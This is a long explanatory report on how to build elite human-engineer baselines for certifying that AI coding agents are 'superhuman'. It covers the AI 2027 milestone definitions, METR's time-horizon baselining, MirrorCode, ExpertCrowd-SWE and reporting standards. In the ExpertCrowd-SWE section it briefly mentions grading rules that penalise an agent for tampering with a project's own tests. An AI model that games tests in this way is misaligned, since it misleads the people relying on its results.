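# Elite human engineer baselines for certifying superhuman coding ability

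## What does it mean to call an AI superhuman at coding?

An AI system is superhuman at a task when it outperforms people at that task. This is easy to check in chess, because games have clear results and a public ranking identifies the best players. It is harder to check in coding, because a program can be correct but slow, or fast but hard to maintain, and no ranking covers the engineers who write software inside companies. Anyone who claims that an AI codes better than humans therefore has to specify which humans and what "better" means.

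The AI systems at issue are agents, which are AI models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor and a shell, where programmers type commands. An agent opens files, changes them, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again. To judge an agent, researchers give the same tasks to people, called baseliners, whose times or scores form the human baseline. Most baseliners so far have been competent professionals, such as the contractors who attempt tasks for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. An elite baseline would come from top engineers in the relevant speciality.

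### Why anyone would want a certificate

AI companies build AI by writing software. An August 2026 report by IFP, a US think tank, divides AI research into two abilities: software engineering, which turns ideas into experiments and training runs, and research taste, the judgement about which experiments are worth trying. An AI that took over the engineering would let a company test its ideas faster, and some of those ideas would produce an AI even better at engineering. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, depicts this loop at a fictional company. Co-author Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that automated coding in the scenario leads to superintelligence in about a year.

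That speed is contested. IFP found only limited evidence that today's partial automation accelerates AI progress in general, and said that even full automation might only sustain the current trend. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, however, reports early signs of the loop in today's systems and warns that existing institutions are not equipped for the consequences.

Governments want to know when such a loop begins but can't easily tell from outside. Partly because companies use their new systems internally first, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) urges policymakers to consider standardised reporting and to fund third-party measurement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that no real-time indicators give early warning of rapid gains, and suggests tracking measures such as the share of research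 engineering tasks that agents complete. IFP wants risk thresholds beyond which government and companies would consider moving people and computing power from automated research to safety work or wider use of existing AI.

Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on their engineers' productivity and AI's role in their development work, but according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), neither company has proposed a value at which those figures would trigger limits. "Superhuman coder" is an obvious candidate for a threshold because it is defined by numbers and a comparison with humans. But it would measure ability, which is only part of what governments want to know. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) caution that capability benchmarks may not reflect how much work AI takes over, and propose tracking measures such as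 how researchers spend their time.

### The superhuman coder, clause by clause

The best-known definition comes from *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the forecast behind *AI 2027*. It defines a superhuman coder as an AI system that meets two conditions. First, a company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many of the system's agents as it has human research engineers. Second, those agents must, on average, do the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

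The 5% limits how much of a company's compute budget can go to running the agents. Lifland and Jurkovic chose the figure because they expected AI companies to be spending roughly that share of their computing on automated research by then. Because 5% of a bigger budget runs more agents, the milestone depends on the company as well as the model, and the same model could qualify at one company but not at another with a smaller budget.

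The number of agents scales with the staff. A company with 200 research engineers would need to run 6,000 agents. If each works at 30 times the best engineer's pace, their combined output equals that of 180,000 such engineers, or 900 for every human on the payroll. (This assumes that the work divides neatly among them, which real projects rarely allow.)

Speed is measured by the time taken to finish a task. Lifland and Jurkovic say the agent need not write or "think" 30 times as fast as a person. On a job that takes the best engineer 60 working days, an agent has two, presumably including time spent waiting for programs to compile. Because the requirement is an average, an agent may take longer on some jobs if it is quicker on others.

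The definition's breadth clause includes coding tasks in any human researcher's area of expertise, and no single engineer is the best at all of them. The best engineer at making chips run efficiently may be ordinary at building data pipelines. Beating one celebrated engineer at every task would therefore not show that an AI meets the definition. Elsewhere in the same forecast, the standard is to do as good a job as all of the company's programmers combined. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) later restates the definition in terms of a hypothetical company whose coders are all as competent as its best one, each sped up 30 times and copied 30 times. Anyone designing a test would have to choose whether to compare the AI with one engineer, a whole staff, or a staff of sped-up copies.

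The definition does not cover coming up with research ideas. A superhuman coder has to implement experiments, but people may still decide which ones to run. Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first such system to have at least the research taste of a median researcher at a leading company, though they did not require it.

### The automated coder

By the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project had a new headline milestone, the automated coder, which "can fully automate an AGI project's coding work, replacing the project's entire coding staff". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do almost everything.) According to a footnote, an AI qualifies if, with 5% of a present-day company's computing and no human coders, it could get coding done as fast as the company's human coders would without AI.

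AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) restates the same idea as a choice, with the milestone arriving when a company building AGI would "rather lay off all of their human software engineers" than stop using AI for software engineering. The project's August 2026 update keeps this test but applies it to the leading AI company.

The automated coder definition no longer uses the best engineer as its baseline. It compares a company with only AI coders to the same company with only human ones, so the AI side can make up in volume for what it lacks in skill. An automated coder might lose to the top engineer on many individual tasks, provided it can somehow get through the whole range of work. It also has no multiple of 30 to reach, which is what the project means by a weaker efficiency requirement. Lifland calls the superhuman coder "similar but somewhat stronger". "Somewhat" looks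 odd for a definition that includes a factor of 900, unless one expects AI to get cheaper and faster very quickly once it can do the work at all.

The automated coder is also a high bar. In the August update, Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, estimates that by the time AI coders alone could replace human coders alone, AI would be speeding up engineers by a factor of about 20. The project's full model gives 32. He estimated that the speed-up at the time of writing was a factor of 2. The large figure makes sense if a few kinds of task remain hard for AI long after it has made the rest trivial.

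One commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that no company actually has to choose between giving up its engineers and giving up its AI. A company that gave up either would fall behind its rivals, so nobody can settle a dispute about the milestone by watching what companies do. The commenter also described a spectrum of layoffs, from those that would be catastrophic, through those that would be a big setback, to those that have already happened because the engineers weren't worth their pay. This leaves unclear where on the spectrum the milestone falls. The reply conceded these weaknesses but said that the alternatives the project had considered all seemed worse. In a LessWrong discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), another reader asked how anyone would know that the milestone had been reached.

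The objection about observability seems right, though the operational footnote partly answers the complaint about vagueness by choosing a specific point on the spectrum, equal speed with either workforce. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence uses a different hypothetical, defining full automation of AI research as the point at which the leading company could fire its entire technical staff and its rate of technical progress would fall by less than 25%. This standard is much harder to meet than matching people without AI, because the AI working alone must nearly match people and AI working together. It also includes research ideas. The post warns that changing the definition can double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

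### Which humans

Both milestones leave out most of the people against whom a tester might measure an agent. From the easiest to beat to the hardest, the candidates are:

1. A typical professional, who writes software for a living but has no special knowledge of the field.
2. A specialist new to the task, who knows the field but has never seen this codebase.
3. A maintainer, who has looked after this code for months or years.
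4. The best engineer in one company.
5. The best engineer in the world at this kind of work.
6. The best team, in which several such engineers divide the job.

Skill and context both vary along this list. Context is what an engineer already knows about the code or the problem before starting the task. The maintainer may be less skilled than the specialist but does better because of context. Lifland and Jurkovic cite a finding that METR's baseliners took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to resolve issues in METR's own code. They add that familiarity should matter less on long tasks, where a newcomer has time to acquire it.

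The order is therefore only a default. On a two-hour repair, a brilliant engineer who joined last week may well lose to the ordinary colleague who wrote the module. The order holds only if the people in the lower half of the list become familiar with the code first, so a tester who reports a win over "the company's best engineer" should say whether that engineer knew the code beforehand.

The superhuman coder milestone sets its speed requirement by the best engineer in one company, rather than the best in the world. The automated coder milestone compares the AI with the company's existing team, which may be much weaker than the best team anyone could assemble.

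### Better, faster or cheaper

"Superhuman" can also mean that the agent produces a better result than the human in the same time, that it reaches the same result sooner, or that it reaches the same result for less money.

*AI 2027* defines a superhuman coder as an agent that can do the tasks the best engineer does, but faster and more cheaply. The agent doesn't have to write better code than that engineer.

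AI may reach superhuman skill, speed and cost at different times. In April 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic estimated from METR's data that agents were already about 5 times faster than the human baseliners on average, and perhaps 5 to 10 times cheaper. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model they took as their starting point, could succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take people about 15 minutes. Jurkovic guessed that the first systems with a superhuman coder's skills, by contrast, would need to become 10 to 100 times cheaper per hour of work before they undercut a human engineer. The forecast therefore treats cost and speed as a separate gap that AI has to cross after it has the skill.

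Spending more can also improve quality. Someone who runs an agent 50 times and keeps the best attempt will get a better result than from a single run, at 50 times the price. A claim about quality therefore means little unless it states a budget. For RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks, Lifland and Jurkovic adopt a rule of cost parity, under which the AI's computing may cost no more than the wages of a human doing the same task to the same level.

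The engineers chosen for comparison can be a poor match for the claim being made about an AI, as a hypothetical case shows. A company wants to speed up a training program that takes 100 minutes to run, without changing its output. Everyone gets one eight-hour day. The company's best engineer, the world's best engineer and the team have all studied the code beforehand.

| Who worked on it | Running time at the end of the day |
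|---|---|
| Typical professional | 80 minutes |
| Specialist new to the code | 65 minutes |
| Maintainer | 55 minutes |
| **The agent** | **50 minutes** |
| Best engineer in the company | 42 minutes |
| Best engineer in the world | 38 minutes |
| Best team | 30 minutes |

On quality, the agent beats the professional, the specialist and the maintainer, but loses to everyone else in the comparison. A developer could therefore truthfully claim that its agent outdid an expert on the expert's own code, even though a rival could cite the same results to show that it fell short of a single good engineer.

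The agent got down to 50 minutes after two hours and $150 of computing, then made no further progress. The company's best engineer, at $300 an hour, reached 50 minutes after five hours, at a cost of $1,500. The agent therefore reached that mark two and a half times as fast as the engineer, at a tenth of the cost. No such ratio exists for the engineer's final time of 42 minutes, because the agent never reached it.

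The agent fails the *AI 2027* standard on this task in two ways. It could not match the engineer's result, and even where it could keep up, its factor of two and a half was far below the required 30. This task doesn't settle whether the agent is an automated coder, because a company choosing between its staff and its agents would have to weigh all of its coding work, and this was one program.

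## Who are the humans that coding agents are measured against today?

Most of the people coding agents have been measured against so far are specialists new to the task. METR has collected hundreds of attempts by such people, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes how it did so.

METR chose human working time as a single scale for comparing the weak models of 2019 with the much stronger ones of 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Every task therefore needs a human completion time, and the horizon depends on who supplied those times.

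### How METR timed its baseliners

The original suite had 170 tasks. A collection called HCAST supplied 97, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These take people from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven research engineering tasks of eight hours each. METR wrote another 66 that take only seconds, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password.

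Kwa and colleagues drew on over 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours. On HCAST and RE-Bench, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, although an appendix lists all 286 successes under HCAST alone, out of about 460 attempts. METR employees did the very short tasks and succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts. METR had no human baseline for 21 HCAST tasks, so its researchers estimated how long a person would take.

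The baseliners on the longer tasks were contractors who worked in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

Baseliners on HCAST tasks worked in the same computing environment as the agents. METR recorded their screens and sound to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for finishing and for finishing faster than other baseliners. It excluded attempts where baseliners used forbidden AI tools. It also left failed attempts out of its time calculations, which tends to make hard tasks look shorter than they are.

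RE-Bench tasks are open-ended, so the contractors had eight hours to get the best score they could. METR averaged the scores of those who had worked for seven to nine hours, and an agent had to reach that average to succeed. These contractors could use AI tools, which Kwa and colleagues warn may have raised their scores.

METR also watched 50 of the recordings to see how people spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, they spent between a quarter and three quarters of it reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they had once known, such as how to set up a certain kind of network connection. An engineer who did that kind of work every day would presumably have skipped much of this.

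### From human times to a time horizon

METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by the baseliners who succeeded (for two times, the square root of their product). If one baseliner needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, rather than the one hour the faster person took or the ordinary average of two and a half. Kwa and colleagues prefer the geometric mean because a few people take far longer than the rest, and because it predicts agents' success better.

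Each agent then attempts every task about eight times. METR fits a curve to the results using this formula:

P(success) = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*))

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and β describes how steeply the agent's success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. METR already has *t* for every task, and finds the values of *h* and β that best match the agent's record. If a family contains *n* similar tasks, METR gives each one a weight of 1/√*n* so that a large family doesn't dominate.

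When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and σ(0) is 0.5, so *h* is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If an agent has a horizon of two hours and β is 1 (with natural logarithms), the formula predicts that it will succeed on two thirds of one-hour tasks and one third of four-hour tasks.

The formula depends only on the ratio of *h* to *t*, so if METR had hired people who were five times as fast on every task, every horizon would have been a fifth of its published value for the same agent performance. Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, which would have been about 22 minutes with the faster people.

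Human time is also an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for an AI. In one HCAST task, people had to find a fact in a folder of papers. METR made a harder version by scrambling the file names and no longer saying which paper held the answer. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1, another OpenAI model, succeeded 50% of the time instead of 34%. The original task gave a name for the paper that didn't quite match the file name, so o1 often searched for that name, found nothing and guessed.

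### Contractors and maintainers

To see how much context matters, Kwa and colleagues at METR took five recent issues from an internal repository, all real work for METR's staff, and split one in two. They recorded how long the repository's maintainers took and gave the same issues to contractors and to three models of the time (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1). Maintainers then graded the contractors' and models' code as they would a colleague's, from 0 for a change that needed a fundamental rework to 1 for a change they could accept as it stood.

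Contractor times exist for four of the six tasks.

| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Ratio | Contractor's score | o1's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| Issue 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | about 5.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| Issue 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 18.6 | 0.75 | 0 |

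The range of 5 to 18 that Lifland and Jurkovic cite therefore comes from only four pairs of times. The lowest ratio is probably too low, because the contractor on issue 8 scored only 0.25 and would have needed more time to produce something the maintainers could accept. The contractor on the second part of issue 9 worked on a slightly different version of the task.

Three of these tasks were five-minute jobs by the maintainers' times, so o1, whose horizon METR put at about 39 minutes, should have done well on all three. It did well on two, but none of the models completed the third, issue 11, in some 30 attempts, even though it only involved writing simple comments in ten files. All four tasks take over an hour by the contractors' times, so a model with a 39-minute horizon should fail more often than not, which fits the mixed results better. In their appendix, Kwa and colleagues say only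 that the agents' performance is "not inconsistent" with the contractors' times, and four tasks can hardly support a stronger claim.

Contractors and models also struggled for different reasons. The contractors often didn't know the tools and methods the codebase relied on, and one question was "what is DVC?" (a program for tracking data). The models knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of a real codebase. So even if contractor times matched how hard tasks were for models in early 2025, they may not match how hard tasks are for later models.

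A smaller check suggests that the gap narrows on longer tasks. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from fixes to open-source programs, includes estimates of how long each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four fixes estimated at under 15 minutes. Two fixes estimated at one to four hours took them between two and three hours, within the estimated range. This fits Lifland and Jurkovic's expectation that familiarity matters less on long tasks, though two tasks are weak evidence.

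### Were the baseliners good enough?

One objection to METR's figures is that the baseliners were too weak. About half the attempts on the longer suites failed. Kwa and colleagues attribute some of these failures to a lack of expertise. They say that baseliners' skill varied significantly and that METR probably didn't always match people with the right tasks. If strong engineers would have finished in a third of the time, a two-hour horizon would correspond to only 40 minutes of their work.

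Kwa and colleagues at METR think their baseliners were much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make the measured times shorter than a typical professional's. They attribute many of the baseliners' failures to the payment scheme, which gave contractors a reason to guess or give up early and move on to a task where they expected to earn more. They also recalculated their results using only the best time on each task with at least two baselines, and again using only the baseliners whose abilities they were most confident in. The results largely held. But these checks only partly answer concerns about the baselines, because METR was mainly interested in how fast time horizons grow, and that rate could stay the same even if every horizon were three times too long.

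METR largely agrees with its critics about its baseliners' lack of context. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where METR publishes new measurements, says that its human times "likely overestimate how long a human expert takes". Professionals usually know the projects they work on, whereas METR's baseliners started without that knowledge. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelance contractor could do in two hours. It also says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do eight hours of an experienced employee's normal work.

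METR argues for measuring people who lack prior context because the agents lack it too. It designed the tasks to be self-contained so that they would be fair to both. Timing maintainers on their own code would partly measure what they had learned over months or years, which an agent new to the repository has had no chance to learn.

This is a good reason to use people without context, but not a reason to use people of ordinary professional skill. METR could have given the same unfamiliar tasks to the best engineers it could find, and the comparison would have been just as fair. METR says that highly skilled baseliners can finish tasks far faster than average employees. Its published horizons are therefore useful for comparing models, but they can't show that an agent has caught up with a company's best engineer.

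### Estimates in place of measurements

A superhuman coder would have to handle long projects as well as quick repairs, but METR has very few human times for long tasks. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a new version of its suite with 228 tasks (METR, 2026). The new version has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. Five of the 31 have a measured human time, compared with six of the earlier 14, and METR estimated the times for the other 26.

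Where METR lacks reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or the times of people who were checking that a task worked. The new version also revised the human times of 26 existing tasks. Between the two versions, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizon of a late-2023 GPT-4 model fell by more than half. METR attributes such changes mainly to the different tasks and to random variation between runs.

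METR publishes error margins with its estimates. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate is 320 minutes, with a range of 170 to 729. METR calculates these ranges by resampling the tasks and the agents' runs, so they don't include uncertainty about how long people would take. This omission may matter little for an agent tested mostly on short tasks, but it matters a great deal once the agent's results depend on tasks that nobody has timed.

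Agents have now reached that point. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time horizon page and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. It had said in January that it was working on harder evaluations, but in mid-August the page still listed Time Horizon 1.1 as the current version.

MirrorCode, a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI developed with METR, has much longer tasks. An agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, and the new version must produce exactly the same output on a set of tests, some of which the agent never sees. The 25 programs include Unix utilities, cryptography tools and interpreters (programs that run other programs). Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), introduced the benchmark in June as a way to find the largest software project that AI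 can complete on its own.

One of the programs is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 14 hours for $251. At 40 hours a week, the human estimate is 80 to 680 hours, which makes the agent 6 to 49 times as fast. That range is too wide to show whether the agent reached the superhuman coder's factor of 30 even against an unspecified engineer, let alone a company's best one.

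Models have also probably seen the open-source programs that MirrorCode is based on during training, and Epoch AI accepts that this may inflate the scores. It screened the programs for signs of memorisation. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no signs and failed on some that did, so memorisation is unlikely to fully explain the scores.

Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with 56%, and every model failed on the most complex tasks, according to The Decoder, a news site. One run on one of the largest tasks lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Timing people on the same work would cost far more. Three engineers who each needed 17 weeks for gotree would together spend almost a year of working time reproducing a program that already exists.

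### The author's solution as the bar

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with a single solution written by an engineer who already knows the code, and does not time people.

The engineer chooses a codebase, writes a request for a change, makes the change, and writes a program to grade other people's solutions. Most of the grading criteria test how the software behaves, and their weights add up to 1. Missing an essential requirement caps the score, and on some tasks a serious violation, such as tampering with the project's own tests, reduces it to 0. Before a task enters the benchmark, the engineer's solution must score 1 and the unchanged code must score 0. Engineers may use AI to help set up the computing environment, but they must write the solution without it.

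Seventeen engineers wrote the final 100 tasks. The median request is only 148 words long, while the median solution changes 471 lines of code.

The task authors' perfect score was guaranteed, because they picked the problem, wrote the marking scheme, and would have had any task rejected if they scored less on it. A senior engineer checked every task, including its solution, its grader and some trial runs by AI models, but Vrdoljak and colleagues report no attempt by a second person to solve one. They also don't report how long the task authors took, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent is faster than an expert. For its original suite, METR at least made sure that someone had completed every task from the instructions provided.

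Claude Opus 5.5 averages 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, and only about a quarter of each model's runs earn full marks. The missing third may not be the distance between these agents and a human expert, because another expert, new to the code and working from the same 148 words, might lose marks as well. On the hardest task, an addition to a compiler, all seven models scored between 2.3% and 2.7%. Current agents may be unable to do it, or the request may leave out something that the author assumed, although the benchmark's rules forbid this. A few attempts by other engineers would help to settle the question.

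Task selection also favours the humans. Vrdoljak and colleagues chose the final 100 tasks because they were difficult for current frontier models, which lowers the agents' scores but leaves the authors' own score at 100%.

The benchmark comes from Toptal, a company that supplies freelance specialists and recruited the authors from its own network. Toptal has a commercial interest in showing that its experts can do things that AI can't, which is a reason to want independent human attempts. Outsiders could make them, because Toptal has released 24 of the tasks with their graders.

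### What developers should say about their baseliners

A reader can judge a claim about human performance only if the developer describes the humans. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts in developing *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for how AI companies report the results of tests for dangerous abilities. They wrote it for chemical and biological tests, but say it would be fairly easy to extend to other areas, including AI self-improvement.

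For human baselines, McCaslin and colleagues draw heavily on 2025 work by Wei and colleagues, from which they take several basic criticisms. Some reports claim that a model scores above the human average without making clear how expert the humans were. Many baselines use too few people, which makes the results noisy, and recruitment methods can skew the sample. Researchers sometimes shorten the test for humans to save money, which makes the human results harder to compare with the model's. Wei and colleagues recommend calculating in advance how many people a comparison needs.

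STREAM asks developers who use a human baseline to report:

- how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the developer recruited them;
- how well they did, with a margin of error, and how their test differed from the AI's;
- how much time and which tools they had, what motivated them to do well, and how long they actually spent.

A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer some other way to interpret the scores. If someone else collected the baseline, the developer still has to describe it in its own report. Developers have to name the experts' field and give each group's education or professional experience, because "expert" alone can cover people whose expertise has little to do with the test.

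METR's paper on time horizons would meet this standard fairly well. Kwa and colleagues describe the baseliners' experience, the bonuses, the computing environment and the rules on AI tools. However, they report the number of attempts but not the number of people, so readers can't tell how many engineers made the 558 attempts on the longer suites. ExpertCrowd-SWE would have to explain why only its authors tried the tasks.

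STREAM does not cover how well the baseliners knew the material beforehand, beyond their general qualifications. This omission matters a lot for coding, given how far METR's contractors fell behind its maintainers, though it may matter little for a biology test, where the questions are new to everyone. A version for coding would need to cover how long each baseliner had worked with the codebase before the timed task began.

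## How can top engineers be recruited and paid for tasks that take hours or days?

In a January post published by METR (2026), one of the time horizon paper's main authors wrote that top engineers, such as employees of AI companies, would be faster than METR's baseliners. The author added that METR had done only as much work as a robust result needed, because creating tasks and paying people to attempt them was "super expensive".

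A tester who wants an elite baseline has to identify the faster engineers, then persuade them to give up several days on terms that bring out their best work.

### Ways to identify top engineers

METR judged its own applicants by a paid sample task, which it expected to take between 15 minutes and eight hours. According to its advertisement *Contractor Software Engineers*, apparently from the winter of 2024–25, people without recognised credentials could apply as long as they could complete challenging tasks in their field.

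A work sample tests people on the kind of work the baseline will measure, and it gives self-taught engineers a fair chance. But even an eight-hour sample can't show how someone handles a week-long project, where a bad design decision may not cause trouble until days later. It also misses people who don't apply, and engineers with demanding, well-paid jobs have little reason to sit an exam for part-time contract work.

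Mercor, which supplies contractors to AI labs, filters applicants by their background and then gives those who pass a trial task. Its advertisement *Human Baseliner for Open-Ended ML Research Tasks*, online in mid-2026, asks for three years of machine learning experience. Applicants must also have attended a top-100 university or worked at a "FAANG" company (Facebook, Amazon, Apple, Netflix or Google) or somewhere comparable. A recruiter can apply this filter by reading a CV, and it finds people who once got through a competitive hiring process. But the biggest technology companies employ tens of thousands of engineers, so having worked at one is weak evidence of being among the best. The filter also excludes good engineers who went to an ordinary university and have only worked at small firms.

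Past employment is better evidence of skill when the old job resembles the test. For *TasteVal*, a benchmark of research judgement, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) hired people with research experience in each task's subject who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Open-source maintainers are easier to assess from outside, because a recruiter can read years of their code and their arguments with reviewers before contacting them. For its own staff, METR's *Senior Software Engineer* asks for at least seven years' experience or equivalent expertise shown through open-source projects or a portfolio. Recruiting only maintainers would miss most of the engineers at AI companies, whose code is secret. Maintainers can also seem more skilled than they are, since their speed on a familiar project comes partly from knowing it well. A tester should watch a maintainer work on someone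 else's code before treating them as elite on it.

Contest rankings are public and hard to fake, but they favour people who solve small, well-defined problems quickly and alone. They miss engineers who are good at keeping large systems running or finding obscure faults in them. Some contests are closer to AI companies' work. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and the record holders would be natural recruits for a task about training efficiency.

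A contest like this may even make some recruitment unnecessary. In July, METR (2026) used the speedrun's history to estimate that each further 1% improvement takes very roughly $2,500 of human labour. The method only works where a suitable contest exists, and it estimates the cost for a community whose members build on each other's records rather than the time one engineer takes under fixed conditions.

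Talent networks have already screened their members. Toptal says its network has more than 30,000 vetted experts, 39 of whom contributed to ExpertCrowd-SWE. Vetting didn't guarantee careful work. Vrdoljak and colleagues report rejecting four submissions because the contributors had never tested their own solutions, and three because the grading was weak, broken or subjective. A network is a quick way to find competent freelancers, but it leaves out people who are happy in permanent jobs, probably including most of the top engineers at AI companies.

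Peer nomination is probably the best way to find a company's best engineer, because colleagues know things that outsiders can't see, such as who finds the fault after everyone else has given up. A tester could ask a dozen specialists separately whom they would want beside them on a hard problem, and approach anyone named more than once. But people tend to nominate friends and good talkers and overlook newcomers, so nominations work better as a source of candidates than as proof of skill. The tester can then use a work sample to choose among the candidates.

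The people who sit the test should be different from the people who wrote it. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* has no separate group of test-takers. *SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark on predicting the results of scientific experiments, recruited separate experts for its human baseline and matched each person's speciality to the questions. Almost three quarters of these experts had doctorates. A coding test needs at least as close a match, because an expert in databases may be a beginner at writing code for AI chips.

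### Why they are hard to get

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that AI testing depends on a very small group of people, whom they call the "evaluative 1%". As models improve, easy questions stop distinguishing between them, so benchmarks need harder ones. Writing hard questions takes deep knowledge of the field, judgement that can't be reduced to rules, familiarity with how AI models fail, and skill at designing tests. Esposito and Zhang say that few people combine all four and that money alone can't produce more of them quickly, because the expertise takes years of practice.

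Esposito and Zhang claim that 10,000 weaker evaluators can't replace 100 excellent ones. Their argument concerns people who write tests, but the claim also applies to baselines, because averaging more ordinary attempts gives a more precise estimate of ordinary performance and still doesn't show what a top engineer would have done. More people could be baseliners than test writers, since baseliners don't need to know how AI models fail or how to design a question. But a baseliner might have to work for a week, whereas writing a question may take an afternoon.

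The shortage is worst in narrow fields. Mercor allows each contractor only one attempt at a task, presumably because anyone would do better the second time. Under that rule, a test with three tasks on chip-level programming and ten attempts at each needs at least ten specialists. Perhaps only a few hundred people in the world are really good at it, and nearly all of them are busy. METR may have had a mild version of this problem, since it says its contractors on software tasks had more experience than those on machine learning or cybersecurity tasks.

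Most top engineers have full-time jobs. Someone who can spare eight hours a week needs five weeks for a 40-hour task, and loses some time at each session remembering where they left off. They can also think about the problem between sessions. METR let its baseliners take breaks whenever they liked and timed them only while they were working. This makes little difference over an afternoon, but over five weeks an engineer may solve the hardest part of a task during breaks, without that time being recorded. Mercor reduces these problems by asking for at least 20 hours a week, which few people with a full-time job can offer.

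Employers can also make recruitment harder. Contracts for senior engineers often require permission for outside work and may give the employer rights to inventions related to its business. An AI research task is almost certainly related to an AI company's business. Baseliners usually have to let the tester record their screens, so an engineer who knows an unpublished way to train models more cheaply would have to reveal it on the recording or do the task without it. Vrdoljak and colleagues forbid task authors to use employers' or clients' code, but a similar rule for baseliners wouldn't solve this problem, because an engineer can reveal a method without using the employer's code.

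Having to work without AI also deters engineers. In February, METR (2026) said that its studies of human productivity were becoming more expensive because people lose more by giving up AI than they used to.

Specialists will sometimes agree to long tasks. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), a Stanford study, 43 researchers recruited through social media, direct approaches and conferences turned research ideas written by people or by AI into finished experiments. Those given human ideas spent an average of 113 hours and those given AI ideas 94 hours, for a total of about 4,400 hours. However, the participants rated their familiarity with their assigned topics at only about 3 out of 5.

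Besides paying participants, the study let them keep their projects and develop these into papers of their own. This reward would be hard to copy when testing coding agents, because a published solution may end up in the next model's training data, and an engineer who has spent a month rebuilding an existing program has little worth publishing. A tester could instead offer to name the engineers who beat the agent, which might appeal to people who enjoy competing.

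### When the best engineer works for the company under test

If an AI company wants to show that its model is a superhuman coder, the natural comparison is with its best engineer, who is on the company's payroll.

This engineer may own shares that would rise in value if the model passed, or may fear for their job if it did. A company looking for customers wants its agent to win, but it might prefer the humans to win if a certificate triggered limits on automated research. An engineer could lower the baseline just by working at a comfortable pace, and no screen recording could distinguish that from an off day. The company could also nominate its second-best engineer, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice.

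An employee who takes the test also learns what the tasks are, so the company could train its model on similar ones. In Esposito and Zhang's model of how benchmarks lose their value, exposing the questions makes scores less informative, but disclosing procedures makes them more informative. They recommend keeping live questions secret but publishing who runs the benchmark and how they select experts. They also want companies that rely on benchmark scores for regulatory approval to disclose the credentials and pay structure of the people who wrote the hardest questions. A tester could apply the same policy to baselines by keeping the tasks private and publishing how it chose and paid the engineers.

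Conflicts of interest are already common in AI evaluation. According to Esposito and Zhang, most of the organisations behind serious comparisons of leading models have ties to the systems they evaluate through employment, funding or access. They add that a company with influence over a benchmark can improve its result without altering any scores, by affecting which questions are included. The choice of baseliners gives such a company another way to improve its result.

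McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers disclose when all of a baseline's experts come from a single research group. This would help, but a reader who learns that all ten experts were the developer's employees still can't tell whether they tried their hardest.

Recruiting from several companies is a stronger safeguard. An engineer from a rival company has a strong incentive to beat the model, although the developer may not want a rival's staff involved in its tests. Former employees are a compromise. Jaffe and Sherburn's experts included people who had recently left leading labs, so testers can hire them. These engineers still have most of their skills, but some may also still own shares in their former employer.

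If the engineer must be a current employee of the developer, an independent tester should choose the engineer, set the tasks and pay a bonus for the result. The developer would release the engineer from normal work for a week or two, which would also deal with the problems of time and permission. Recording employees on work they had to do anyway, as METR did with issues in its own repository, would be even cheaper. Engineers who don't yet know that a job will be used in a comparison have no reason to do it slowly.

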